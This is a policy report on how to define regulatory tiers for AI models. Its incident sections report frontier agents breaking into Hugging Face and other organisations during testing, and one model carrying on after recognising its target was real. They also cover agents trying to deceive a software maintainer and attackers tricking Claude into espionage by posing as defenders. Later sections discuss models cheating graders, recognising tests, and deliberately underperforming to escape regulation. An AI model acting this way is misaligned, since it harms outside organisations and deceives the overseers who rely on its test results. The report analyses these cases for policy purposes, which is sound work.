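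Someone also has to check when weaker models have caught up. Such checks can be fast. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 a week after its launch, four days before Moonshot AI's planned deadline for releasing the weights. A regulator could use the results to decide when to extend a testing duty to models with less compute. It could also drop tests of frontier models for an ability that models anyone can download already have, and spend the money on defences.

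## Which models have caused harm so far

Legislators also need to look at the damage AI has already done, because how soon a weaker model gains an ability doesn't show whether anyone will be harmed by it. Narrow systems and ordinary chatbots account for most of the well-documented harm to individuals, including deaths. Frontier models did most of the hacking in several recent break-ins. None of these cases is large enough to count as a catastrophe under California's and New York's laws (more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage in a single incident).

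### Benefits, sexual images and chatbots

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a statistical model to score applications for childcare benefit, and officials checked the ones with the highest scores. For part of that time, the model's inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Between 2005 and 2019 officials wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of fraud, often demanding tens of thousands of euros back, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The model was only one cause, since some accusations predate it and officials read the law as allowing them to reclaim a whole year's benefit over a small mistake.

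Testing the Dutch model for hacking or weapons skills would have found none. The parents needed rules about how authorities decide on benefits, such as a ban on using nationality and a proper right of appeal. The EU AI Act classifies systems that assess eligibility for public benefits as high-risk.

Sexual image generators have harmed an unknown number of people. In August 2024 the city attorney of San Francisco sued the operators of 16 websites that turn ordinary photographs of women and girls into fake nudes. He said the sites had drawn more than 200 million visits in six months. Many such tools use versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image model from 2022. Its original training took about 150,000 hours on A100 chips, or at most 1.7 × 10^23 operations, which is less than a 500th of the American threshold. Frontier developers have had the same problem. In January 2026 Ofcom, Britain's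 communications regulator, began investigating the social network X after reports that people had used xAI's Grok to make sexual images of real women and of children.

The police can prosecute people who publish such images, if they can find those people. But many of the publishers are anonymous, and some are schoolchildren, so it also makes sense to put duties on whoever builds the generator. For an open model, the most useful duty is probably to keep sexual images of children out of the training data, because users can remove a filter later.

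The most serious documented harm involves chatbots. In February 2024, a 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide after months of conversations with a persona on the companion app Character.AI, and his mother sued the company. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counts similar cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection based mainly on news reports. The count covers conversations in which a system encouraged a US user's suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. The database had two such records from 2024, both suicides, and 12 from 2025.

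Of the 12 records from 2025, six concerned individual users, three described safety tests, and three were broad accounts, including a statement by OpenAI about its users. The researchers estimated that these records represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations, nearly all of which must come from the broad accounts. Their search covered both general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT and companion apps, so it doesn't show whether weaker models are worse. An allegation in a lawsuit also doesn't prove that a chatbot caused a death.

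The product's design probably matters more here than the model's capability. A 2025 California law on companion chatbots addresses the problem directly by requiring operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. The state's frontier law would not address it, even if the chatbot ran on a frontier model, because its threshold for deaths applies to a single incident, and 50 separate suicides would not count as one.

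### Two espionage campaigns

Two espionage campaigns from 2025 allow a rough comparison between a small model and a frontier model. In July, Ukraine's national computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, reported that attackers had emailed malicious software called LameHug to government bodies. The software collected documents from infected computers and used a language model to write its commands. CERT-UA's *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025) attributes the campaign, with moderate confidence, to a hacking group controlled by Russian special services. It gives no figure for infected computers or stolen documents.

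The model was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “LameHug” Malware Deploys AI-Generated Commands*. It is far below the American threshold of 10^26 operations. By the usual formula, a model with 32 billion parameters would reach that only if it were trained on more than 500 trillion tokens. Qwen probably added little to the attack, because competent programmers could have written such routine commands in advance.

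In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a campaign that used Claude against about thirty targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, and says that the attackers succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the work and that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. Claude also made mistakes, such as inventing passwords or presenting public information as secret. The post names no victims, so outsiders can't easily check any of this.

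If Anthropic's account is right, the frontier model saved its users far more labour than the small one did. That fits the claim that new dangers appear first in the most capable models. Rules about proper use would have done little to stop the spies in either campaign, but Anthropic could ban the attackers' accounts and warn the targets because the attackers were using its service. LameHug also reached its model through an online service, but the model was open, so LameHug's makers could have moved it to their own server.

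The Claude case is a better argument for requiring developers to monitor their customers than for requiring tests before release. Anthropic's tests had already shown its models' hacking ability doubling in six months, but the attackers still got Claude to help them by pretending their work was defensive.

### Break-ins during tests

In 2026, frontier models attacked real organisations even though nobody had asked them to. The known cases happened during testing, with some or all of the usual safeguards switched off.

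The most serious incident was the July intrusion into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes it mainly to a research model that OpenAI had built for internal use only. The model's agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also broke into part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, though OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected.

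One of OpenAI's teams saw an agent get forbidden internet access in late May, more than six weeks before the break-in, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not grasp the significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed, or failed to act on, several such warning signs. OpenAI also did not run its system for monitoring models' written reasoning on these tests. It later concluded that the system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, another independent group, published a 91-page analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7–13 July. The account of what happened in May and June therefore relies mainly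 on OpenAI's own statements.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) identifies six runs in which Claude broke into the real systems of three organisations. In the worst incident, which accounts for four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, malicious software published by Claude Mythos 5 ran on 15 outside systems. The instructions wrongly said the models had no internet access, so they mostly took what they found for part of a simulation. Opus 4.7 carried on even after recognising that its target was real. Anthropic says basic techniques were enough, which suggests that a somewhat weaker model with the same freedom might also have broken in.

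AISI found similar behaviour in its own tests that July. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that AISI had not authorised. The worst was an attempt to trick the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real-world harm. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not break out of their test environment, as Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* points out.

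| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

These figures suggest that Mythos 5 was more prone to such behaviour than the other models, but they are weaker evidence than they look. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind, so the runs were not independent. Even if the runs had been independent, a model that misbehaved in 6% of runs would have about a 7% chance of completing 44 runs without misbehaving.

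Because of the test conditions, these cases are also limited evidence about products on the market. When OpenAI gave its models the instructions and software that ChatGPT normally uses, their tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than 100-fold. But developers run models internally without those protections, so the incidents are direct evidence about the risks of internal use. A rule that took effect at release would have come too late, and one that depended on a customer's use would not have applied.

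Company-wide duties like those Ball and Ramakrishnan propose fit these cases best, since the failures were in monitoring and in passing on warnings. California's SB 53 covers internal use, but it might not have required a report of these incidents. Three of its four kinds of "critical safety incident" involve death, injury or an actual catastrophe. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's incident might fit the fourth kind, but Anthropic's probably would not. AISI is not a developer, so the state frontier laws don't cover how it runs its tests.

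### The cases side by side

The table lists the cases roughly in order of documented harm. The order of the middle cases is debatable because it requires weighing humiliation against stolen data.

| Case | Who was affected | Worst documented harm | In public use? | Rule most likely to help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots and self-harm | Eight individual cases in US records for 2024–25; true number unknown | Death | Yes | Duties on chatbot operators |
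| Dutch childcare benefits | About 26,000 parents, not all through the model | Ruinous debts | Yes | Rules on benefit decisions |
| Sexual image generators | Unknown | Sexual abuse and humiliation, including of children | Yes | Criminal law, plus duties on makers of small models |
| Espionage with Claude | About 30 targets, a few of them breached | Theft of private data | Yes | Monitoring by the developer |
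| Hugging Face intrusion | Hugging Face, some other services and OpenAI | Limited theft of private data; stolen credentials | No | Company-wide duties |
| Anthropic's test breaches | Three organisations, plus other systems that ran the software | Access to a company's data and credentials | No | Company-wide duties, extended to outside testers |
| LameHug | Ukrainian government bodies; number unpublished | Theft of documents | Yes | Criminal law and better security |
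| AISI's tests | A few people whom agents tried to deceive | None found | No | Security rules for testers |

The Dutch and chatbot cases support rules on how models are used. The image generators support some duties on weaker models, because a frontier tier would not cover most of these generators and the people who misuse them are hard to catch. LameHug adds little to the case for regulating small models, because a safety test of Qwen would hardly have changed the attack.

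The frontier cases support special duties for the companies that build such models. They provide less support for a threshold of 10^26 operations, because the models' training compute is not public. If one of those models turned out to have used 8 × 10^25 operations, the case for monitoring it would be just as strong.

### What incident databases record

A few famous cases can't show how common each kind of harm is. The largest attempt to count is *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), which merged three public databases into 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026. It used language models to identify the company that provided or deployed each system.

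The name of the company behind an incident doesn't show how capable the system was. Two of the incidents, both from November 2024, involve Alphabet. Its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. A law that classified companies would put both systems in the same tier, while a compute threshold might cover only the chatbot.

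Some records name the model. The AI Incident Database entry on LameHug lists the Qwen model, but it also lists a file server and a website among the "implicated AI systems", and names Hugging Face as a developer alongside Alibaba. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lets readers filter 44 incidents by model, but it includes only agents that clearly acted against their users' intentions, so a case like the Dutch one could not appear in it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that the public databases also lack activity logs and details of the systems. Nobody can use these databases to count how many incidents involved models trained with more than 10^26 operations and how many involved models trained with fewer.

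The MIT AI Risk Repository attributes around half of the incidents in the AI Incident Database to systems that generate video, voices or images, and finds that fraud and targeted manipulation made up a growing share of incidents between 2021 and 2025. Atherton (2026) writes in *AI Incident Roundup* that deepfake-enabled fraud is now "a default business model". Defrauding someone with a cloned voice doesn't require a frontier language model, so most of the harm reported in the press probably falls outside the American tiers.

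Much of the recorded harm also falls outside the main use-based categories. Under the EU AI Act, 35% of recorded incidents would involve high-risk systems and 3% would involve prohibited ones, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*. The remaining 62% would fall under lighter duties or general law. A language model made these classifications, so the percentages are approximate.

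### Why the counts mislead

The Stanford AI Index recorded 149 incidents in 2023 and 362 in 2025, according to *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026). Mengesha and colleagues warn that such a count combines how often systems do harm, how much people use them, and how often someone reports the harm. If use tripled and the share of harms reported stayed the same, the harm per use would have fallen by about a fifth, even though the count more than doubled.

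The rate of break-ins during testing depends heavily on what is counted and how the tests are set up. Anthropic found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, while AISI found unsanctioned actions in one run in 12. Mythos 5 took part in both sets of tests. The rates differ partly because AISI also counted failed attempts and partly because it gave every agent open internet access. Neither figure measures how often ordinary customers would encounter such behavior.

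Uneven reporting could distort a comparison between tiers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) expects public interest in AI to inflate the count of incidents, and the count to shrink as AI becomes routine and journalists lose interest in individual cases. News reports also favour sudden, dramatic events. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that its data probably under-count slow harms such as emotional dependence. Most reports are in English, although the editor of the AI Incident Database has searched Balkan news for cases it had missed, according to the database's round-up for February to April 2026.

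Break-ins by frontier models may be especially easy to miss. The first two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed Claude in their systems, whereas the Dutch parents knew that the tax authority was demanding money from them. Allmendinger and colleagues found that the companies involved report fewer than 2% of incidents themselves. A developer that never searches its logs would appear safer than Anthropic, which searched 141,006 runs and published the results.

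Databases can also overstate the frontier's share of harm by including tests. Three of the 12 chatbot records from 2025 describe safety tests in which no member of the public was harmed, but a simple count gives each the same weight as a death. Including a test is more reasonable when it affects outsiders. The incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental body, labels Anthropic's breaches an AI incident in *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), which is reasonable because the models entered real companies' systems.

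### What a record without catastrophe can prove

So far no AI incident on record has killed 50 people at once, which might seem a good reason to drop the top tier. But if each model has an independent chance p of causing a disaster, the chance that n models cause none is

(1 − p)^n.

If each of 50 frontier models had a 5% chance of causing a disaster, which would be an appalling risk, there would still be about an 8% chance that none of them did. The $1 million rule in the earlier cost example broke even at a 1-in-2,000 chance of a $10 billion disaster. To rule out a chance that high with 95% confidence, regulators would need a clean record from about 6,000 models. Kumar and Manning expect only 81 models above the American threshold by the end of 2028.

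The record is more informative for weaker models because there are so many of them. At 2,000 new models a year, three years without a disaster would provide the 6,000 models needed, which would be a fair argument for exempting weak models from the $1 million rule. The argument fails for a $1 trillion disaster, because the break-even chance is then 100 times lower and regulators would need about 600,000 models without a disaster.

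Regulators can learn more from near misses than from the absence of disasters. AISI reports that in several of its cases the margin between failure and success was narrow, and human vigilance, rather than a technical barrier, made the difference. The calculation also assumes that next year's models will be about as dangerous as last year's. Until 2026 no model had completed AISI's 32-step network attack, so the absence of disasters before then reflects a period when models could not have carried out such an attack.

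## Whether tests can show which tier a model belongs in

Regulators who need to act before a disaster happens have to rely on tests to learn how dangerous a model is, and some proposals would also use test results to decide which models the law covers. But developers have a reason to influence their scores when a point or two can cost them millions of dollars.

A developer can exploit random variation in test scores to avoid regulation. Suppose a law covers any model that completes at least 50 of 100 tasks, and a model has a 55% chance of completing each one. It will score below 50 about 13% of the time. A developer that runs the test five times and submits only the lowest score has about an even chance of escaping the law without changing the model.

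A regulator can stop that trick by running the test itself. Four other causes of error are harder to deal with: faulty or leaked questions, the test setup, developers who gain from a low score, and models that behave differently when they detect a test.

### Faulty and leaked questions

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 tasks in which a model has to fix a problem in real software, and automatic tests check the fix. It is called "Verified" because software developers screened the tasks to remove faulty ones. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that models had often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that fixed every problem properly could therefore lose about 16 points out of 100.

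OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, so they could recall fixes they couldn't work out themselves. Faulty marking lowers a model's score and leaked questions raise it, so adding a fixed amount to every score wouldn't correct them. A tier based on this benchmark could have exempted capable models and covered weaker ones that had memorized answers, even if every developer had been honest.

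### The setup of the test

To act and not just answer questions, a model needs software that testers call a harness. The harness passes the model information, carries out its commands and may help it keep track of a long task. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles run by the ARC Prize Foundation. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, the foundation reported that it scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context, which is the information available to it at any moment. A law covering models that score at least 80% would have applied to Astra only if it was tested with the second harness.

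The foundation treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure, which is sensible for comparing developers. A safety regulator has more reason to care about the higher figure, because a criminal will use whatever harness works best. But if regulators rely on each developer to build the best harness it can, the score partly measures the developer's effort, and a developer that wants a low score can try less hard. Someone may also write a better harness a month after the test and take an exempt model past the threshold without changing its parameters.

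The scoring rules can matter even more. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the result was 11 hours if attempts in which the model cheated counted as failures, more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, and 71 hours under another scoring rule. METR did not consider these figures robust, and had already warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

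A law that covered models with a horizon of at least 40 hours, roughly a working week, would include Sol under two of the three scores. It isn't obvious which score a legislature should use. A model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task, but if it cheated by getting around the grading software, it has shown some of the skill that a hacking threshold is supposed to detect.

### Developers who gain from a low score

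A developer can avoid a capability trigger by not testing, as Ball and Ramakrishnan warned. Suppose a thorough test costs $200,000, and the developer thinks there is a 30% chance that the result will subject its model to duties costing $5 million. The expected cost of testing is then $1.7 million, while not testing costs nothing unless something goes wrong.

This is an argument about incentives, and no one has yet measured the effect under a law of this kind. Some developers do investigate voluntarily. Anthropic, for example, searched its own test runs for break-ins, but finding them did not put it in a stricter tier. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that the public depends on large developers for much of what it knows about the risks of advanced AI, so a rule that discouraged them from investigating would also leave regulators less informed about every other model.

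A developer that is legally required to test a model can still make it look less capable by allowing few attempts, using poor tools, or training the model to fail at the relevant tasks. In a similar case, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced in September 2015 that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that detected official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The deception was discovered after researchers measured emissions on ordinary roads. Regulators have no easy way to make a similar check on an AI model that nobody outside the company has used.

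### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's engineers deliberately programmed the cars to detect a test. A language model can learn to recognise tests during training even if nobody intends it, perhaps because test problems are tidier than real ones. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. In one OpenAI training run, its measured rate rose from 2% to 20.6%.

A model can recognise a test without behaving differently in it, so that tenfold rise doesn't show that the model hid anything. If a model did hide its abilities, though, such a rise could change whether the law covers it. Suppose the law covers models that complete at least 40% of a set of hacking tasks, and a model can complete 45% but deliberately fails whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises 2% of the tasks as tests, it scores about 44% and the law covers it. If it recognises 20.6%, it scores about 36% and the law doesn't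 cover it.

Models can also mistake real situations for tests, as Anthropic's models did when they took real companies' systems for part of a simulation. Tests are a poor guide to how such a model will behave, though its ability is at least visible.

Detecting sandbagging is still unreliable. In an exercise that AISI published in December 2025, one team trained some models to underperform and another team tried to identify them. The second team could not reliably distinguish these models from ones that were simply weak. Further training on the task did bring out hidden ability, but it sometimes also improved models that had not been trained to underperform, so a higher score did not prove sandbagging. A regulator could use such methods to decide which models to examine more closely, but a court would probably want better evidence before penalising a developer.

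### The order's classified benchmark

Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is meant to prevent some of this gaming by keeping the test secret. It tells several agencies to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for hacking ability and to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's main electronic intelligence agency, decides after consulting other officials. A developer can ask whether a model under development qualifies, but the agencies share their assessments only "as appropriate".

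The government can classify a model without the developer's consent, although handing the model over is voluntary. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, as saying that developers can't see or contest the benchmark behind the label. WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication, adds that the order doesn't define "advanced cyber capabilities" or give the government a deadline for answering developers. However, a wrong classification does a developer little direct harm as long as the label leads only to a request for up to 30 days' access.

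The government has kept secret both the benchmark and the framework that explains how the reviews work. It finished the framework by early August and decided not to publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites people briefed on the framework, who say it covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term.

The framework also excludes open models, so a model's tier doesn't depend on ability alone. The Chinese open model Kimi K3 would be excluded however well it scored. One lobbyist told Axios, in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), that the framework was never the right tool for such models because it relies on developers to cooperate voluntarily. That reasonably explains why the government can't review Kimi K3 before release, but the NSA could still test it afterwards, as AISI and CAISI did.

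### What secrecy protects

Even critics see some reason to keep the test questions classified. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that secrecy stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* notes that criminals could also use a detailed public benchmark to improve their own systems. Secrecy is much less useful against most of the errors described above.

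| Cause of error | Effect of keeping the benchmark secret |
|---|---|
| Leaked questions | Helps a great deal, because the questions stay out of training data |
| Faulty questions | Makes them harder to find, because few people can check |
| Setup of the test | None; the score still depends on the harness and the marking rules |
| Developers who want a low score | Helps partly; they can't train against particular questions but can weaken hacking ability in general |
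| Models that recognise a test | Little, because the model sees the questions when it takes the test |

Testing can also leak the questions if a model runs on its developer's computers, where staff may be able to read what testers send. The framework reportedly requires high-security storage and detailed logs of who has access to a model under review, which should reduce this risk.

The benefits of hiding the questions do little to justify hiding the framework. Nobody could learn how to attack a network from a clear definition of "state-of-the-art." The companies with the most to gain from gaming the rules have seen more of them than anyone else outside government. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reviewed a draft and sent joint comments, according to a Politico report that Campus Technology cites. The White House accepted their request to let developers keep running comparison tests on models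 during development without interference.

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that American export controls have long combined the two approaches. The government published thresholds, such as encryption key length, so that companies could tell whether the rules applied to them, but kept its assessment methods classified. This precedent supports publishing the definitions and the kinds of ability that trigger a review. It is less helpful for setting an exact line, because a model's hacking score, unlike the length of a key, can change with the harness.

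### What secrecy costs

The main drawback is that nobody outside government can catch a mistake. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no outside validation, and suggests that federally funded research centres check the assessments. If the NSA's harness were poor and a dangerous model scored below the threshold, the developer would have no reason to complain, and nobody else outside government would have the information to do so.

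Public oversight is also weak. Hickok notes that the order requires no unclassified reports to Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. On 3 August five Democratic senators asked officials to explain how they would classify models and how a developer could appeal. The senators offered to accept a classified annex, so officials could answer without publishing the test itself. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later refused to release key documents to a nonprofit, Protect Democracy Project, despite an agreement the two sides reached in September after a freedom of information lawsuit.

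An independent public test would make the secrecy easier to accept, because outsiders could compare its results with the NSA's decisions. CAISI, a civilian body in the Commerce Department, used to provide something close to that. In June the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cited reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that CAISI had stopped publishing research by November and that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in June that OpenAI would rather have CAISI run the evaluations, partly because the company already works closely with it.

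Secrecy may also give large developers a reason to score high on the test. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that smaller and open-source developers fear customers will prefer closed models that seem "government-approved". If they are right, a large developer might want its model to count as covered, and a regulator that guarded only against sandbagging would not be checking for inflated scores.

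Semafor's *View* offers a partial defence. It argues that nobody yet knows how to certify that a model is safe, so the practical purpose of the review is to give the government a head start on new attacks and defences, which it would want to keep private anyway. If so, secrecy is easier to justify, since intelligence agencies don't normally publish what they learn. But then customers should not treat a completed review as a sign that a model is safe, and legislators should not treat the label as a finding others can rely on.

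### How the government has used it

Very little is known about how the NSA has applied the benchmark. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that the company had submitted Astra for review and found the process "productive". It isn't clear from his statement whether the NSA classified Astra as covered, how Astra scored or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result. Neither the companies nor the government has to publish results or say which companies took part.

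The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in late August that the agency wanted access to "all the models". He did not say whether any developer had provided an unreleased one, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

The programme may also miss models that developers keep to themselves. The America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* argues that the order's access rules apply only to models that a company plans to release to outsiders, although a developer may ask about a model earlier. The institute, which broadly supports the administration's AI policy, estimates that in early 2026 leading companies' undisclosed models were about two months ahead of the most capable public models. OpenAI might never have had reason to submit the internal research model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion.

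The government's suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June followed a demonstration that users could get around the safeguards on Anthropic's models, and was not a use of the benchmark. Fable 5 is a public version of Claude Mythos 5 with weaker abilities in hacking, biology and some other fields. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used its export control powers to bar foreigners from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company withdrew the models from everyone. Commerce restored access for selected partners on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, according to the America First Policy Institute.

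No public evidence shows that the classified benchmark played any part in this. President Trump had signed the order only ten days earlier, and the benchmark was not due until 1 August. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the suspension as one of the administration's "other approaches", separate from the order. Defense One reports that even parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 during the dispute.

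The reason for the suspension was also different from the one in the order. Officials acted because safeguards had failed, whereas the benchmark measures hacking ability. If someone discovers a way around a model's safeguards, the public version becomes more dangerous, but a test of the underlying model could give the same score as before.

The label could still lead to export controls. The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing, but WSGR Data Advisor points out that this doesn't address export controls and that a covered model would be a strong candidate for them. If developers come to expect export controls, they will have much more to gain from a low score.

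Two members of Congress, Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, want to make NSA reviews compulsory. Their American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would give the agency 30 days to examine a covered model before release, and this could be extended by another 30. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model, unless the government missed its deadline. The Commerce Department would write the regulations for covered models, so the definition might be public even if the tests were not. An unexplained score would matter far more under this bill than under the order, because it could delay a harmless model or let a dangerous one through. A developer that thought the NSA was wrong would need a way to see the result and challenge it.

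## Ways to define tiers that do not rest on benchmark scores

A developer can hardly challenge a score it isn't allowed to see, but a public test is easier to game. Legislators can avoid part of this problem by choosing a trigger that depends less on test scores. Most such triggers still use tests somewhere, but a wrong score does less damage.

Five invented systems show how the alternatives differ:

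- A large general-purpose model is one of the three strongest in the world. Its developer trained it with 5 × 10^26 operations and sells access to it, including a version that can work for hours through a web browser and a command line.
- A distilled copy has open weights. Another company trained it on the large model's answers with 4 × 10^24 operations, and it performs like the best models of eight months ago.
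- A biological model designs proteins. A university team trained it with 2 × 10^22 operations, partly on data about viruses, and anyone can download it.
- An old chatbot has 100 million users and no tools. Its model dates from 2023 and took 2 × 10^24 operations.
- A group of 5,000 agents runs on one small model, which took about 7 × 10^23 operations and is two years behind the best. The agents can browse the web, run code, spend small sums and divide up work among themselves.

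If legislators created the top tier to prevent catastrophes, the large model, the distilled copy and the biological model belong in it, at least until someone has examined them. So do the agents, because nobody knows what 5,000 of them could do together. The chatbot may harm its users, but it is too weak to help much with a weapon or a major cyberattack.

### A presumption that the developer can rebut

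Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model belongs in the systemic-risk tier if it has "high impact capabilities", and it is presumed to have them if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission's *Article 52* lets the developer try to rebut this presumption by arguing that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model stays in the tier.

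Orrick explains that the developer bears the burden of proof. The Commission considers how far the training compute exceeds the threshold and anything else that affects the model's capabilities. A company that trained an image generator with 1.2 × 10^25 operations could argue that its model produces only pictures, so it can't write malicious software or guide someone through laboratory work. The developer of the large model, at 50 times the threshold, would need much stronger evidence than a low benchmark score.

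Developers will often use test results in their arguments, so scores still matter. A capability trigger gives developers an incentive to avoid testing, but here a developer gains nothing by skipping the tests, because its model is already in the tier. A presumption based on spending would work in much the same way, and a developer could rebut it by showing that most of the money went on serving customers.

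The evidence is in the records of the developer and the data centre's owner, but in practice regulators mostly take the developer's word for it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that none of the EU, the UK or the US (under its revoked 2023 order) set up an independent technical check on the compute figures that developers report. Bommasani and colleagues warn that a policy can fail if each company decides for itself whether it is covered, and cite an earlier AI rule in New York that many companies gave no sign of following. One possible remedy, suggested in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), is to supply the newest AI chips only to developers that accept oversight. A developer that hid a training run would then risk losing access to the chips for its next one.

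A rebuttable presumption can correct over-inclusion but not under-inclusion, since it lets the image generator leave the tier but does not bring in the distilled copy, the biological model or the agents. A legislature could partly fix this by having some models inherit the tier of the model they were made from. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have done so for altered copies. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a covered model fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations would have remained a "covered model derivative", and one fine-tuned with more would have counted as a new covered model. Extending inheritance to distilled models would require developers to disclose which model each was distilled from.

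### Distance from the leading models

A tier can also be defined by comparing models with each other. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit funded by AI companies, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. *Our mission* gives this definition for membership purposes and says that the Forum deliberately made it broader than the current state of the art so that more companies could contribute. The Forum did not design the definition as a legal trigger, but it would be easy to adapt into one.

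The definition uses benchmarks or assessments of dangerous abilities only to compare models. If a faulty benchmark rejects 16% of correct answers, every model's score falls by a similar proportion and the order barely changes. Leaked questions distort the order more, because they help some models more than others. A benchmark on which all the leading models score 98% can't be used to rank them.

Anyone can test a released model, but only the developer can test one that it keeps for internal use. The developer could stay out of the tier by reporting a poor result or none. If it claimed that the model was no better than last year's products, outsiders couldn't check.

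The number of models in the tier also depends on how fast the field advances. Suppose the best model in wide use for at least a year scores 150 on some index. If ten new models score between 151 and 165, all ten are in the tier. If progress stalls and they score between 146 and 151, perhaps only one is, although the other nine are nearly as capable. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which uses a similar 12-month definition, acknowledges that a slowdown would leave very few systems in scope.

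A moving line also drops models from the tier when they are no less dangerous than before. The distilled copy matches models that came out eight months ago, so it beats every model that has been in use for a year, which puts it in the tier today. In four months, the models it matches will have been in use for a year, and the copy will drop out. Its weights will still be public, and it will still have any dangerous abilities it has now. A moving line is therefore a poor way to decide when a developer's duties should end, though it is a reasonable way to decide which models to study first.

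The biological model never enters the tier because it isn't general-purpose. The 5,000 agents don't enter it either under the Forum's definition, which covers only models. *Frontier AI Auditing* includes whole systems in its definition, so the agents might qualify if someone tested them as a group.

### Designation by a regulator

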